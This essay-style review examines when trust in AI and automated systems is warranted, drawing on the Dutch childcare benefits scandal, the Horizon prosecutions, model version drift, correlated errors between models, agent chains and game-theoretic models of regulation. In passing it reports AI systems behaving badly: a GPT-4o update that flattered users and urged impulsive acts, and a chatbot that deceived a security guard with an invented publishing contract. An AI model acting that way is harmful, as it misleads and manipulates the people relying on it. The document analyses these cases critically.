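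Organisations can escape blame as well as cost. In *AI vs "AI"* (2021), Lewis, Marsh and Pitt argue that the label "AI" helps organisations do this by encouraging people to see a fairly simple program as something like a mind that can be blamed. One of their examples is a call-centre company that proposed to watch staff at home through webcams linked to an "artificial intelligence system". The paper describes the technology as pattern recognition and rule checking, and calling it AI as a way to exert control without taking responsibility.

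Their other main example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. In England, the exam regulator used a formula based partly on each school's past results, which lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Many people blamed the algorithm, but Lewis and colleagues point out that it followed the rules its designers had set. They add that those responsible kept their posts, which is not quite right, since the head of the regulator resigned within two weeks.

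The students also got the government to abandon the formula within four days. They had all received their grades on the same morning, could compare them with friends' grades, and protested together. Comparing results and protesting together is much harder for people who receive bad decisions one at a time, by letter, over several years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to review. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score based on indicators that included income and, between 2016 and 2018, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why a score was high.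 The Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

A high score could be a good reason to open a file and still be poor evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of all applications contain a serious error, compared with 30% of the 2,000 applications with the highest scores. The model would then help officials decide where to look, but 1,400 of those 2,000 families would have made no serious error.

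Officials nevertheless treated many families as suspects and could suspend their payments during an investigation. The administration also read the law as requiring families to repay a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or failing to pay part of their own contribution. Many debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parents could not get the usual repayment plan.

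Parents could appeal, but they did not know how the model had scored them, so they could not dispute the score. Many could not find out which document was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. *The Sanction of Authority* argues that people trust institutions more when they see that the system itself limits power, so they need not depend on the goodwill of powerful individuals. The Netherlands had such limits on paper, including the right to appeal, but in practice they gave these parents little protection.

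Officials reviewed the flagged applications and judges heard the appeals, so people were already making the decisions. The right to a human decision that Powers and colleagues discuss would therefore have changed little by itself. The officials also needed to know the reasons for a score and to be free to excuse a missing signature.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised more than 30,000 of them as victims. Some had lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,600 children of affected parents went into care between 2015 and 2021, but its comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had made such placements more common.

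The model caused only part of the harm. Many of the worst cases began when a fraud team investigated all the clients of a particular childcare agency, and the repayment rule came from the law and the way officials and judges read it. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families into this procedure, but it would not have helped those it still sent. The rule made h very large, and the people who applied it did not bear the consequences of their errors.

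Control over the records can also hide such errors. If officials recorded a family's application as incorrect because one signature was missing, that case would have counted as a success for the model, and a test against the administration's own files would have overstated the model's performance. An independent test would have required asking the families.

### The presumption that computers work

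In England and Wales, the law can make a computer's errors hard to contest. Courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical.

The Post Office had just begun to install Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon did not use AI. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, most of which the Post Office prosecuted itself.

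A sub-postmaster could see that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Under the presumption, the sub-postmaster therefore had to find the error, even though k was highest for them. In 2019, after 555 claimants had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases.

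The legal presumption that computers work correctly has some merit. Without it, a driver accused of speeding could demand an expert witness on the camera's software. But a speed camera has a narrow task and a known method of calibration, whereas an accounting network or an AI system can fail in ways that only its operator can notice. Courts could keep the presumption for simple devices and otherwise require whoever holds a system's fault records to disclose them before relying on its output.

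### When distrust is the right response

The Horizon and Dutch systems made mistakes, but Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that people can also be right to distrust a system that performs well. They imagine a program that estimates a person's risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified it, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may still distrust it because the insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, because she cannot see how the program works, or because she thinks no machine should make such serious decisions.

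The case for distrust is even stronger if the customer is likely to fall ill. An accurate score then costs her money, and a more accurate program would be worse for her. Checklists for trustworthy AI can miss this because nothing is wrong with the system, and Paaßen and colleagues criticise these checklists for concentrating on the system. The insurer's incentive to overestimate her risk is weaker evidence for distrust. If good audits keep finding no overestimates, she has little reason to think her own score is too high, though she still has good reason to want the audits to continue.

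But distrust can also harm people a system would help. A doctor could use the same program to find a cancer early. With the clinic's payoffs, someone who insists on the guideline when a program is right 95% of the time loses 3.5 per case. The people institutions have treated worst have the best reasons to distrust them, and often need their help the most. A mother who had to repay a year's childcare benefit because of one missing signature may never claim a benefit again, even one she is entitled to.

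Part of the answer, according to Paaßen and colleagues, is that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. The patient can accept the program's score when her doctor uses it to arrange a scan, and object when her insurer uses it to set a price. This works only if the two uses stay separate. If the insurer can get the doctor's records, her only protection may be to refuse the test, and then she loses the scan. A law against passing on the score would help her, but convincing her that the program is accurate would not.

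Distrust should also meet the standard that Jacovi and colleagues set for trust. It is warranted if it responds to what the system and its owner do. Warranted distrust of the insurer, for example, would weaken if the insurer stopped using the scores against customers. Someone who would reject every program from every institution, whatever its conduct, will sometimes be right, but only by coincidence.

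### Choices that are not really choices

Distrusting an AI system does little for people who cannot act on their distrust. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI can leave people without a real choice even when it offers them plenty of options. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that change people's lives, are hard to reverse, and leave them aware of the life they did not choose. She contrasted opting with drifting, in which a person slides into a future through circumstance.

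Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. For example, a careers program ranks several professions and labels some realistic and others risky. A student picks one and feels she has decided for herself, although the program had already influenced which futures seemed worth considering. This resembles what the political theorist Steven Lukes called the third face of power, the capacity to shape what people perceive, want and believe. Bahrami (2025) also relates Lukes's idea to AI.

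Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place where he could meet an agent to sign it. Nobody came, so he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

The guard was deceived, which is a simpler wrong than Ji's main concern. Ji's argument is more useful on recourse. Ji points out that researchers who study how people contest automated decisions usually ask how a person can get a better result from the system, and take the system's goal for granted. A Dutch family that learned which receipt to send would have had recourse in this sense, but still no say in whether one missing receipt should cost a year's benefit.

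One objection is that parents, teachers and newspapers have always influenced which careers seem realistic. Ji replies that AI does this on a new scale and with new intensity, but the paper is a philosophical argument and measures neither. AI could also make more careers seem realistic. A teenager who has never met a lawyer or a scientist may first hear from a chatbot that she could become one. Ji acknowledges that disadvantaged people have fewer trusted guides and takes this as a reason to worry about bad guidance from AI, but it is equally a reason not to withhold good guidance. Whether her reliance on the chatbot is warranted depends largely on whether she can hear from anyone else and on who gains from the way it ranks her options.

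### Turning to AI out of distrust in people

People may also turn to AI because they distrust the humans available to them. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university to imagine 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each, the students chose whether to turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance.

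The students chose an adult in 35% of cases, the chatbot in 28% and a peer in 25%. The chatbot was the favourite mainly for factual questions. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict who would choose it in three situations where it was popular. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

The evidence for this link is thin. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the model's was 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations. These figures varied widely between tests. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise the model's average precision, which was between 0.86 and 0.88. But average precision is high whenever most people make the same choice. In the nine situations where the chatbot dominated, students chose it about 74% of the time, so random guessing would score about 0.74 there.

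The study also did not experimentally vary participants' trust in people, so something else could explain both the distrust and the choice of AI. The participants were mostly women of about 19 at a single university, and on average they still reported more trust in adults than in AI. Those who favoured AI tended to come from better-off homes, which does not suggest that they had nobody else to ask. Most of the situations had no right answer, so the study cannot show whether choosing the chatbot was a good decision.

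Suppose deferred trust is nevertheless common. In the decision rule, a patient's discovery that her local doctor is careless lowers a, the value of the alternative, but gives her no evidence about p, the chance that the chatbot is right. Her discovery supports the conclusion that the chatbot is now worth a try. If she instead concludes that the chatbot is probably right because the doctor was wrong, she has moved her trust to something she knows no more about than before.

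### Warranted, excusable and compelled reliance

When the value of the clinic's guideline fell from 4 to 1, checking the program's output and then relying on it became the best choice, worth 2.2. It would be odd to call the nurses wrong for choosing this. A bad alternative can make reliance warranted if the nurses have decent evidence of how the program performs on their patients.

The nurses are still worse off than before, by 1.8 per case. This is bad luck if the guideline lost its value because a new infection had spread. But if the program's supplier had bought the guideline's publisher and stopped updating the guideline, the supplier would have gained a customer by making the clinic's position worse. In that case, the nurses would be right to use the program but also right to resent having to. Their use of it would not be evidence that the program deserved their trust or that they had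 agreed to the arrangement.

The nurses' decision to rely on the system is sound even if an injustice produced the need for it, and their complaint against the supplier is sound too. Treating their reliance as unwarranted because of the injustice would require them to give their patients worse treatment to make a point about the supplier.

Reliance can be excusable without being warranted. A mother with a feverish child, six hours from the nearest doctor, might ask a chatbot what to do. If she knows that it has done well in tests on such questions in her language, her reliance may be warranted. If she has no way of finding out, and follows it because it sounds calm and kind, nobody should blame her, but her reasons for trusting it don't depend on how well it performs, and she would have followed a worse chatbot just as readily. Her poor alternatives explain why she took the risk, but they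 don't make those reasons any better. Someone could improve her position by bringing a doctor closer, or by testing the chatbot and telling her the result.

In other cases, the people who bear a system's errors do not decide whether to rely on it. The Dutch parents never relied on the risk model, and most did not know that it existed. Officials relied on it, so their reliance needs a justification, and that justification must take full account of the harm to the parents. The sub-postmasters did use Horizon every working day, but the Post Office required them to, so the question of whether relying on it was right should be put to the Post Office rather than to them.

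Many cases fall in between. A tenant may be free to refuse a landlord's screening program and look elsewhere, but not if every landlord in the city uses the same one. A public agency could find out how many people use its chatbot only because they have no good alternative by offering a random group of users a competent person to talk to, with no extra wait, and recording how many switch. Counting users would not show this.

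## Technology that changes faster than its users' experience

People who can choose freely between a chatbot and a human adviser usually go by how well each has served them before. This is a good reason only if the chatbot still works as it did then. A nurse who has used the same blood pressure monitor for ten years knows a lot about how it will behave tomorrow. She knows much less about how an AI program will behave, even after using it for three years, if its maker replaces it every few months, because most of her experience is with versions that no longer exist.

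### How far experience lags behind

A simple model shows how large her error can get. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the works discussed here proposes it. Suppose the nurse has an estimate of how often a program is right. Each month the program's true reliability drifts by d percentage points, and what she sees at work closes a share s of the gap between her estimate and the truth. If the gap this month is g, then:

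next month's gap = (1 − s)g + d

The gap stops growing once the amount she learns each month, sg, equals the drift, d, so it settles at d/s. With a drift of one point a month and s = 0.1, the gap is 7.2 points after a year and eventually settles at ten points for as long as the drift continues.

The nurse's estimate lags behind changes in reliability, so she relies too much on a program that is getting worse and too little on one that is improving. Suppose the clinic's X-ray program improves by one point a month from 80%, and her estimate starts out correct. In month 8 the program reaches 88%, the point above which relying on it unchecked is better than using the clinic's guideline, but her estimate doesn't pass 88% until month 17. In month 16 she is still using the guideline, which is worth 4, when following the program is worth 8. If the program instead declines by a point a month from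 97%, it reaches 88% in month 9, but she keeps relying on it through month 17, when doing so is worth 0.

Learning faster (a higher s) would shrink the lag but make her estimate less steady. If she sees the results of 20 cases a month, chance alone will move the monthly success rate of a program that is right 90% of the time by about 7 points up or down. With s = 0.5, she would lag by only 2 points, but chance would typically throw her estimate off by another 4. With s = 0.1, she would lag by 10 points, and chance would add only about 1.5. If she has given up on the program, s is zero, and her estimate falls further behind with every improvement.

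A user who noticed the trend could correct for it by adding ten points to her estimate. That correction works only if the drift is steady, but AI products tend to change in jumps, when a company releases a new version.

### A new version under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company realised something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

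Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

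Sycophancy can make experience move the user's estimate away from the truth, whereas in the lag model experience always moves it towards the truth, though slowly. A user whose chatbot starts praising her business plan may conclude that it has become better at understanding business, so her trust rises as the advice gets worse. Trust like this fails the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues more badly than trust that doesn't respond to the AI's quality at all.

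OpenAI also did not announce the change, which it expected to be subtle. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so someone who had used GPT-4o since its launch had used about six versions. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes in future, to explain known limitations, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

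A company's announcement of an update can prompt users to recheck a program, but it can't warn them about a fault the company has missed. Users of a narrow program can do some of the checking themselves. The clinic could keep 50 X-rays with known diagnoses and run them through the program after every update. If it treated six or more errors as an alarm, it would catch a fall from 95% to 80% accuracy about 95% of the time, with a false alarm after about 4% of harmless updates. It would catch a fall from 95% to 92% only about a fifth of the time. Even so, an afternoon's test would reveal a serious fault that might take the nurse many months to notice at work. Sycophancy is harder to test for, because advice about a marriage or a business plan can't be checked against known answers.

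### Right on average and right every time

A program can also give different answers without any update. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that posed the same task with different details, and each model answered every question six times.

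The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six answers to work out how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. If each answer had an independent 3% risk of error, all 16 would have been right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

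Which figure matters depends on what a person relies on the model for. The single-try figure, which is the p in the decision rule, is right for a single answer or for many answers whose gains and losses add up. The consistency figure matters when one wrong answer spoils the whole job, or when a person has stopped checking because the model has handled the same sort of question before. Much everyday reliance is a habit of this kind, so the 86% is more informative for most settled users.

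A model's accuracy on one question was a poor guide to its accuracy on nearly identical ones. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four such questions, it usually made all its errors on one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user could therefore see 18 correct answers in a row and then get a wrong answer to a question that looks just like the others. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a model may also give no sign when it has entered a rare situation that it handles badly.

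Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the 86% is not an everyday success rate. It also does not mean that the models are less dependable than people. People who tried one question from each group, without calculators or other tools, were right 91% of the time, but nobody tested whether they would answer correctly 16 times in a row.

The results also show how quickly a user's experience can go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% for consistency and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%, so someone who formed their habits on the earlier version may now be checking too much. A setting can matter nearly as much as a new version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% with high reasoning effort and 74.3% with low. If a company lowered this setting to save money, its customers would be using a much less consistent product under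 the same name.

### Habits learned from people

People and AI models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. In an earlier, larger pool of questions from Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76% correct) and best on reading images (84%). The 18 models did best on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and worst on images (83%). We reasonably assume that a colleague who can solve a logic puzzle can also count the mugs on a table. Someone who assumes the same of a chatbot will check the puzzle and trust the count, when she should do the opposite. She may also miss a wrong count, since many of the wrong answers were off by just one.

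In their 2025 essay, Powers and colleagues argue that conversational interfaces encourage people to carry over habits of trust like this one. They reject the common comparison between language models and pocket calculators. A calculator gives the same answer every time, does one kind of task, and doesn't display phrases such as "let me think about it". Children also usually learn some arithmetic before they get a calculator, so they can recognise an absurd result, whereas people can ask a language model about subjects they know nothing about. People normally weigh the risk before trusting an unfamiliar adviser, but Powers and colleagues think they skip this step with language models because relying on them from the start saves effort.

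People judge competence partly by effort. A careful letter of reference used to be good evidence about a job applicant because it took the writer time, but a language model can produce one in 30 seconds. For the same reason, the length and patience of a chatbot's answer are poor evidence that the answer is right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested one human-like cue, a warm style. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. About half the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, and the rest used a neutral one. Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

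When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. Both versions were right equally often, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Participants could look up the answers, but this did not solve the problem. Some checked every answer and others checked none, depending mostly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. The stakes were low and the chatbot was wrong far more often than a current product would be on such questions, so the experiment is better evidence that warmth can mislead people than of how often it does.

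How people respond to human-like design can depend on how much they know about the subject. In an experiment with 1,256 people on financial advice, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) found that people who knew little about finance tended to see less risk in following a chatbot that seemed more human, because they thought it more competent. People who knew more tended to see more risk in following such a chatbot. The study measured perceptions, not whether anyone followed bad advice. Small cues may also matter less than designers fear. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" did not seem more human overall.

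### Asking a second model

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while people who searched the web were not. The researchers had planted the chatbot's wrong answers, so another system had no particular reason to repeat them. A second model may be a weaker check on errors that a model makes by itself, because other models often make them too. For example, one question asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment but has since become Guyana, so models that learned from older text may all give the same outdated answer.

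Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 between 15 models on two sets of test questions. Suppose that two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and that the correlation is 0.4. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. For 1,000 questions, the results are:

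| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 846 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 108 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 46 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.2% |

A user who assumes that the models err independently will expect the second to expose 90 of the first one's 100 errors, but it exposes only 54. Checking the second model still helps. With the clinic's payoffs, following the first model alone is worth 5 on average, while following both models when they agree and the guideline when they don't would be worth about 7.1, minus the cost of asking the second model. If the models' errors were unrelated, the 7.1 would be 8.4.

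Comparing two models' answers won't alert a user to an error if both give the same wrong answer, which often happens even when a question has more than two possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A few of the hardest questions had a faulty option or referred to a document the models had not seen, which may have slightly inflated the agreement among wrong answers.

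A second opinion from another AI model may not become more independent as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Accurate models make fewer errors, so two of them may still be wrong together less often, but the errors that remain are the ones a second model is least likely to expose.

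Using a second model from another developer does little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using the models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true or false. In one version of the test, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, shared acceptance rose slightly. The second model's accuracy usually matters more than who developed it.

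Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed hard science questions that students had put to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 50 times each. When at least 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Human advisers seem to err more independently than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A colleague who hasn't asked a chatbot may therefore give a better second opinion than a more accurate AI model. A laboratory test of the patient's sputum would be better still, because its errors have little to do with anything people have written.

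### Agents that act over many steps

A chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it, but AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, often act before anyone reviews their output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding what evidence is needed to rely on such agents. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who pointed out that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that built it.

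The framework starts with who is relying on the agent, which could be a developer, another agent or a whole organisation. The next factors are how much a human controls the agent and whether others will later build on its output. These factors determine which of five properties matter most: whether the output does its job, whether it fits the rest of the project, whether anyone can check it, whether the agent behaves consistently, and how much damage a failure would do.

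Suppose an agent writes a short fix for a faulty program. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, she mainly needs it to be correct and to suit the surrounding code, and she has a chance to catch any mistake. If the agent installs the same fix unread, nobody may notice a subtle fault until the program fails in use. She then needs evidence about how badly things could go wrong and whether the agent will behave the same way next time. In terms of the decision rule, p hasn't changed, but h has risen because the error will do damage for longer before anyone finds it.

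Agents also change k, the effort of checking. Suppose an agent orders the clinic's medicines by counting the stock from photographs of the shelves, predicting demand, and comparing suppliers. A nurse can read the finished order in two minutes, but it will look sensible even if the agent has miscounted the antibiotics. To catch that error, she would have to count the stock herself, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

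Small risks also accumulate. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. Agents can do better by testing and repairing their own work. Software suits them because a test can often show with little effort whether a program runs. But Pranav V and colleagues note that a fix can pass its test and still depend on an assumption that causes trouble later.

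In their main example, six AI tools from different makers work in a chain that covers planning, design, coding and testing. The developer approves the design once and never rereads it after another agent has written code from it. She still relies on the design, and a mistake in it will be harder to find once thousands of lines of code depend on it. Checking one run of the chain also tells her little if the next run would go differently. Kelly and colleagues measured this problem on single questions, and it is likely to be worse over a long task.

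Pranav V and colleagues suggest that each agent attach a record to the work it hands over, listing the evidence for it and anything the agent could not verify. Such a record could lower k considerably by showing a reviewer where to look. But because the agent writes the record, any error it did not detect will be missing from the list. If the reviewer is another model, it may well miss the same error. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether these records help people catch more mistakes.

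A chain of agents also makes experience go out of date sooner. If each of the six tools changed as often as GPT-4o did, five times a year, some part of the chain would change every 12 days on average. If a developer tested the whole chain thoroughly in January, every tool in it would probably have changed by April.

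## Regulators, journalists and the cost of checking

Few users can retest an AI system every time its maker changes it, so most of them depend on someone else to do it. Powers and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulation alone would not make this dependence justified. Powers has since co-written three papers with game theorists, each modelling the problem. Because of this shared authorship, the papers are not independent tests of the claim, but they include the models' payoffs, so anyone can check the reasoning.

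The models use evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain how behaviour such as fighting or sharing spreads through animal populations. In the social version, people see how others are doing and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so nobody has to be fully rational or well informed. Suppose a share x of a population uses strategy A and the rest use strategy B. In the simplest version:

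rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(payoff of A − payoff of B)

Strategy A spreads whenever it does better than B. An outcome is stable if the population returns to it after a few people switch strategies.

### Why regulators might shirk

*Trust AI Regulation?* models populations of users, developers and regulators, who meet in groups of three, one from each population. The user chooses whether to adopt an AI system. The developer builds either a safe system, at extra cost, or an unsafe one. The regulator either does the job properly, at a cost of c_R, or cuts corners. If the user adopts an unsafe system, a regulator who does the job properly punishes the developer, which costs the regulator a further v.

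Regulators receive funding, b_R, whenever a user adopts a system. In the basic version of the model, users cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, so both kinds receive the same funding and only their costs differ. Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. A user then adopts an unsafe system in a share x(1 − y) of encounters, and doing the job properly changes a regulator's average payoff by:

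−c_R − x(1 − y)v

This expression is negative for all values of x and y, so shirking spreads until no regulator does the job. Developers then face no punishment and stop making their systems safe. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they are still somewhat useful, and reject them if they do more harm than good. Heavier fines for developers make no difference, because the size of the fine does not appear in the expression.

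One possible remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In the paper's example, checking costs a regulator 0.5, and catching an unsafe developer earns 1.5 after subtracting the cost of punishment. If every user adopts AI, checking is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers are safe, there are too few unsafe ones to catch, so regulators become lax and unsafe development returns. Some of the paper's simulations repeat this cycle indefinitely.

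Discerning users are a better remedy. If regulators' records are public and users adopt a system only when its regulator has a good reputation, a regulator who shirks loses funding. When all developers are safe, doing the job changes the regulator's payoff by b_R x − c_R, where b_R is the funding, x is the share of users who adopt on these terms, and c_R is the cost of doing the job. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, this is positive as long as x is more than an eighth. In the paper, the remaining users adopt nothing, but the threshold would be the same if they adopted everything, because they would fund good and bad regulators alike. A fairly small group of users who read regulators' records could therefore keep regulators doing their job for everyone.

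This works only if regulation is affordable. If regulating costs 5 and adoption brings in 4, a regulator loses money even when every user is discerning. In simulations with these costs, safe development never took hold if unsafe AI harmed users. If unsafe AI was merely less useful, safe development appeared and disappeared, and only when regulators received large rewards for catching offenders. In that case, discerning users also adopted less AI than trusting users did, and so missed some of its benefits. When regulation was cheap, discerning users led to safe AI even if unsafe AI was harmful, whereas rewards for regulators alone did not.

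The conclusion that regulators always shirk depends partly on payoffs that omit some of their reasons to work properly. Many inspectors take pride in their work, and some would lose their jobs if they were caught neglecting it. If these reasons outweigh the incentive to shirk, regulators will do the job whether or not users are watching. Compulsory vehicle inspections, which Powers and colleagues accept as a success, do not seem to depend on drivers studying the inspectors' records. The model better fits private audit firms, which have profits to consider and which the paper mentions as one form regulators could take.

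### Journalists as a substitute

Discerning users need to know which regulators are any good, and the model assumes they get accurate information about this for free. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds a population of journalists and other commentators who could supply it. A journalist can pay to investigate, which ensures her advice is right, or save the money and guess. Right advice improves her reputation, and wrong advice damages it. Users either follow the advice or adopt no AI system.

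The paper defines p_w inconsistently. One passage treats it as the probability that a guess is right, but the parameter list and payoff tables treat it as the probability that a guess is wrong. The calculations below follow the tables. The choice does not affect the paper's main simulations, which set p_w at 0.5.

If all users follow the advice, a journalist gains by investigating when:

cost of investigating < p_w × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

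With p_w at 0.5, a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, she would spend up to 2.5 on an investigation.

In one version of the model, journalists investigate developers. The population can then settle into a state in which journalists investigate, users follow their advice, developers build safe systems and regulators do nothing. This state is stable if journalists gain from investigating and if safety costs a developer less than its customers are worth. In the simulations, safety costs 0.5 and customers are worth 4, so the threat of losing customers is enough to keep developers building safe systems without any fine.

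In the other version, journalists investigate regulators, and safe AI still needs regulators who do their job. This arrangement is stable only if investigating is worthwhile for journalists, regulators' funding exceeds their costs, and fines exceed the cost of safety. Having journalists investigate developers directly therefore seems more robust, provided that they can do it.

The model probably makes journalists look more dependable than they would be, because it keeps p_w fixed. A journalist who calls every system safe without investigating is wrong only about unsafe developers. If 2% of developers are unsafe, her chance of being wrong, p_w, is 0.02, and an investigation is worth only 0.1 to her. If investigating costs 0.5, it is worthwhile only while more than 10% of developers are unsafe. Journalists would then lose interest as developers improved, just as regulators do when they are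 paid for each unsafe developer they catch. In practice, a scandal earns a reporter more attention than a report that a product is safe, which would keep some journalists investigating but might also tempt them to exaggerate.

Journalists also need access. Anyone can use Grok, so an outsider could discover that it was searching for Elon Musk's posts. A reporter cannot test a hospital's X-ray program or a tax office's risk model in the same way, and the organisations that control the records have little reason to hand them over.

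In the same paper, two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, also played the four roles. The "journalists" investigated when the reward to their reputation was large enough, and the "regulators" mostly shirked. But the models' instructions listed every payoff, so these results are weak evidence of how real journalists or regulators would behave.

### Trust as less checking

Both of these models count a user as trusting an AI system if she adopts it. But a nurse who uses a program every day and checks every result hardly trusts it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, much as Ferrario and Loi do. This definition applies to AI agents as well as to people, because it refers only to behavior.

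Perret and colleagues modelled pairs of players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A trusting player checks every move until her partner has built up a good record, and then checks only occasionally. When checking substantially reduced a player's payoff and cheating was tempting, this strategy supported more cooperation than checking every move did. It also worked better when players made mistakes, because an unnoticed mistake does not start a round of retaliation. The second advantage does not apply in the clinic, where an unnoticed mistake may give a child the wrong drug.

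Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this idea to users and developers. A developer always builds safe systems or always builds unsafe ones. A user follows one of five strategies:

- **Always adopt**, without checking.
- **Never adopt**.
- **Check every time**, and keep adopting only while the last check found the system safe.
- **Trust after a good record**. She checks every time until she has found the system safe three times in a row, and after that she checks a quarter of the time.
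- **Distrust after a bad record**. She checks every time until she has found the system unsafe three times in a row. After that she stays away from it and checks a quarter of the time, in case it has improved.

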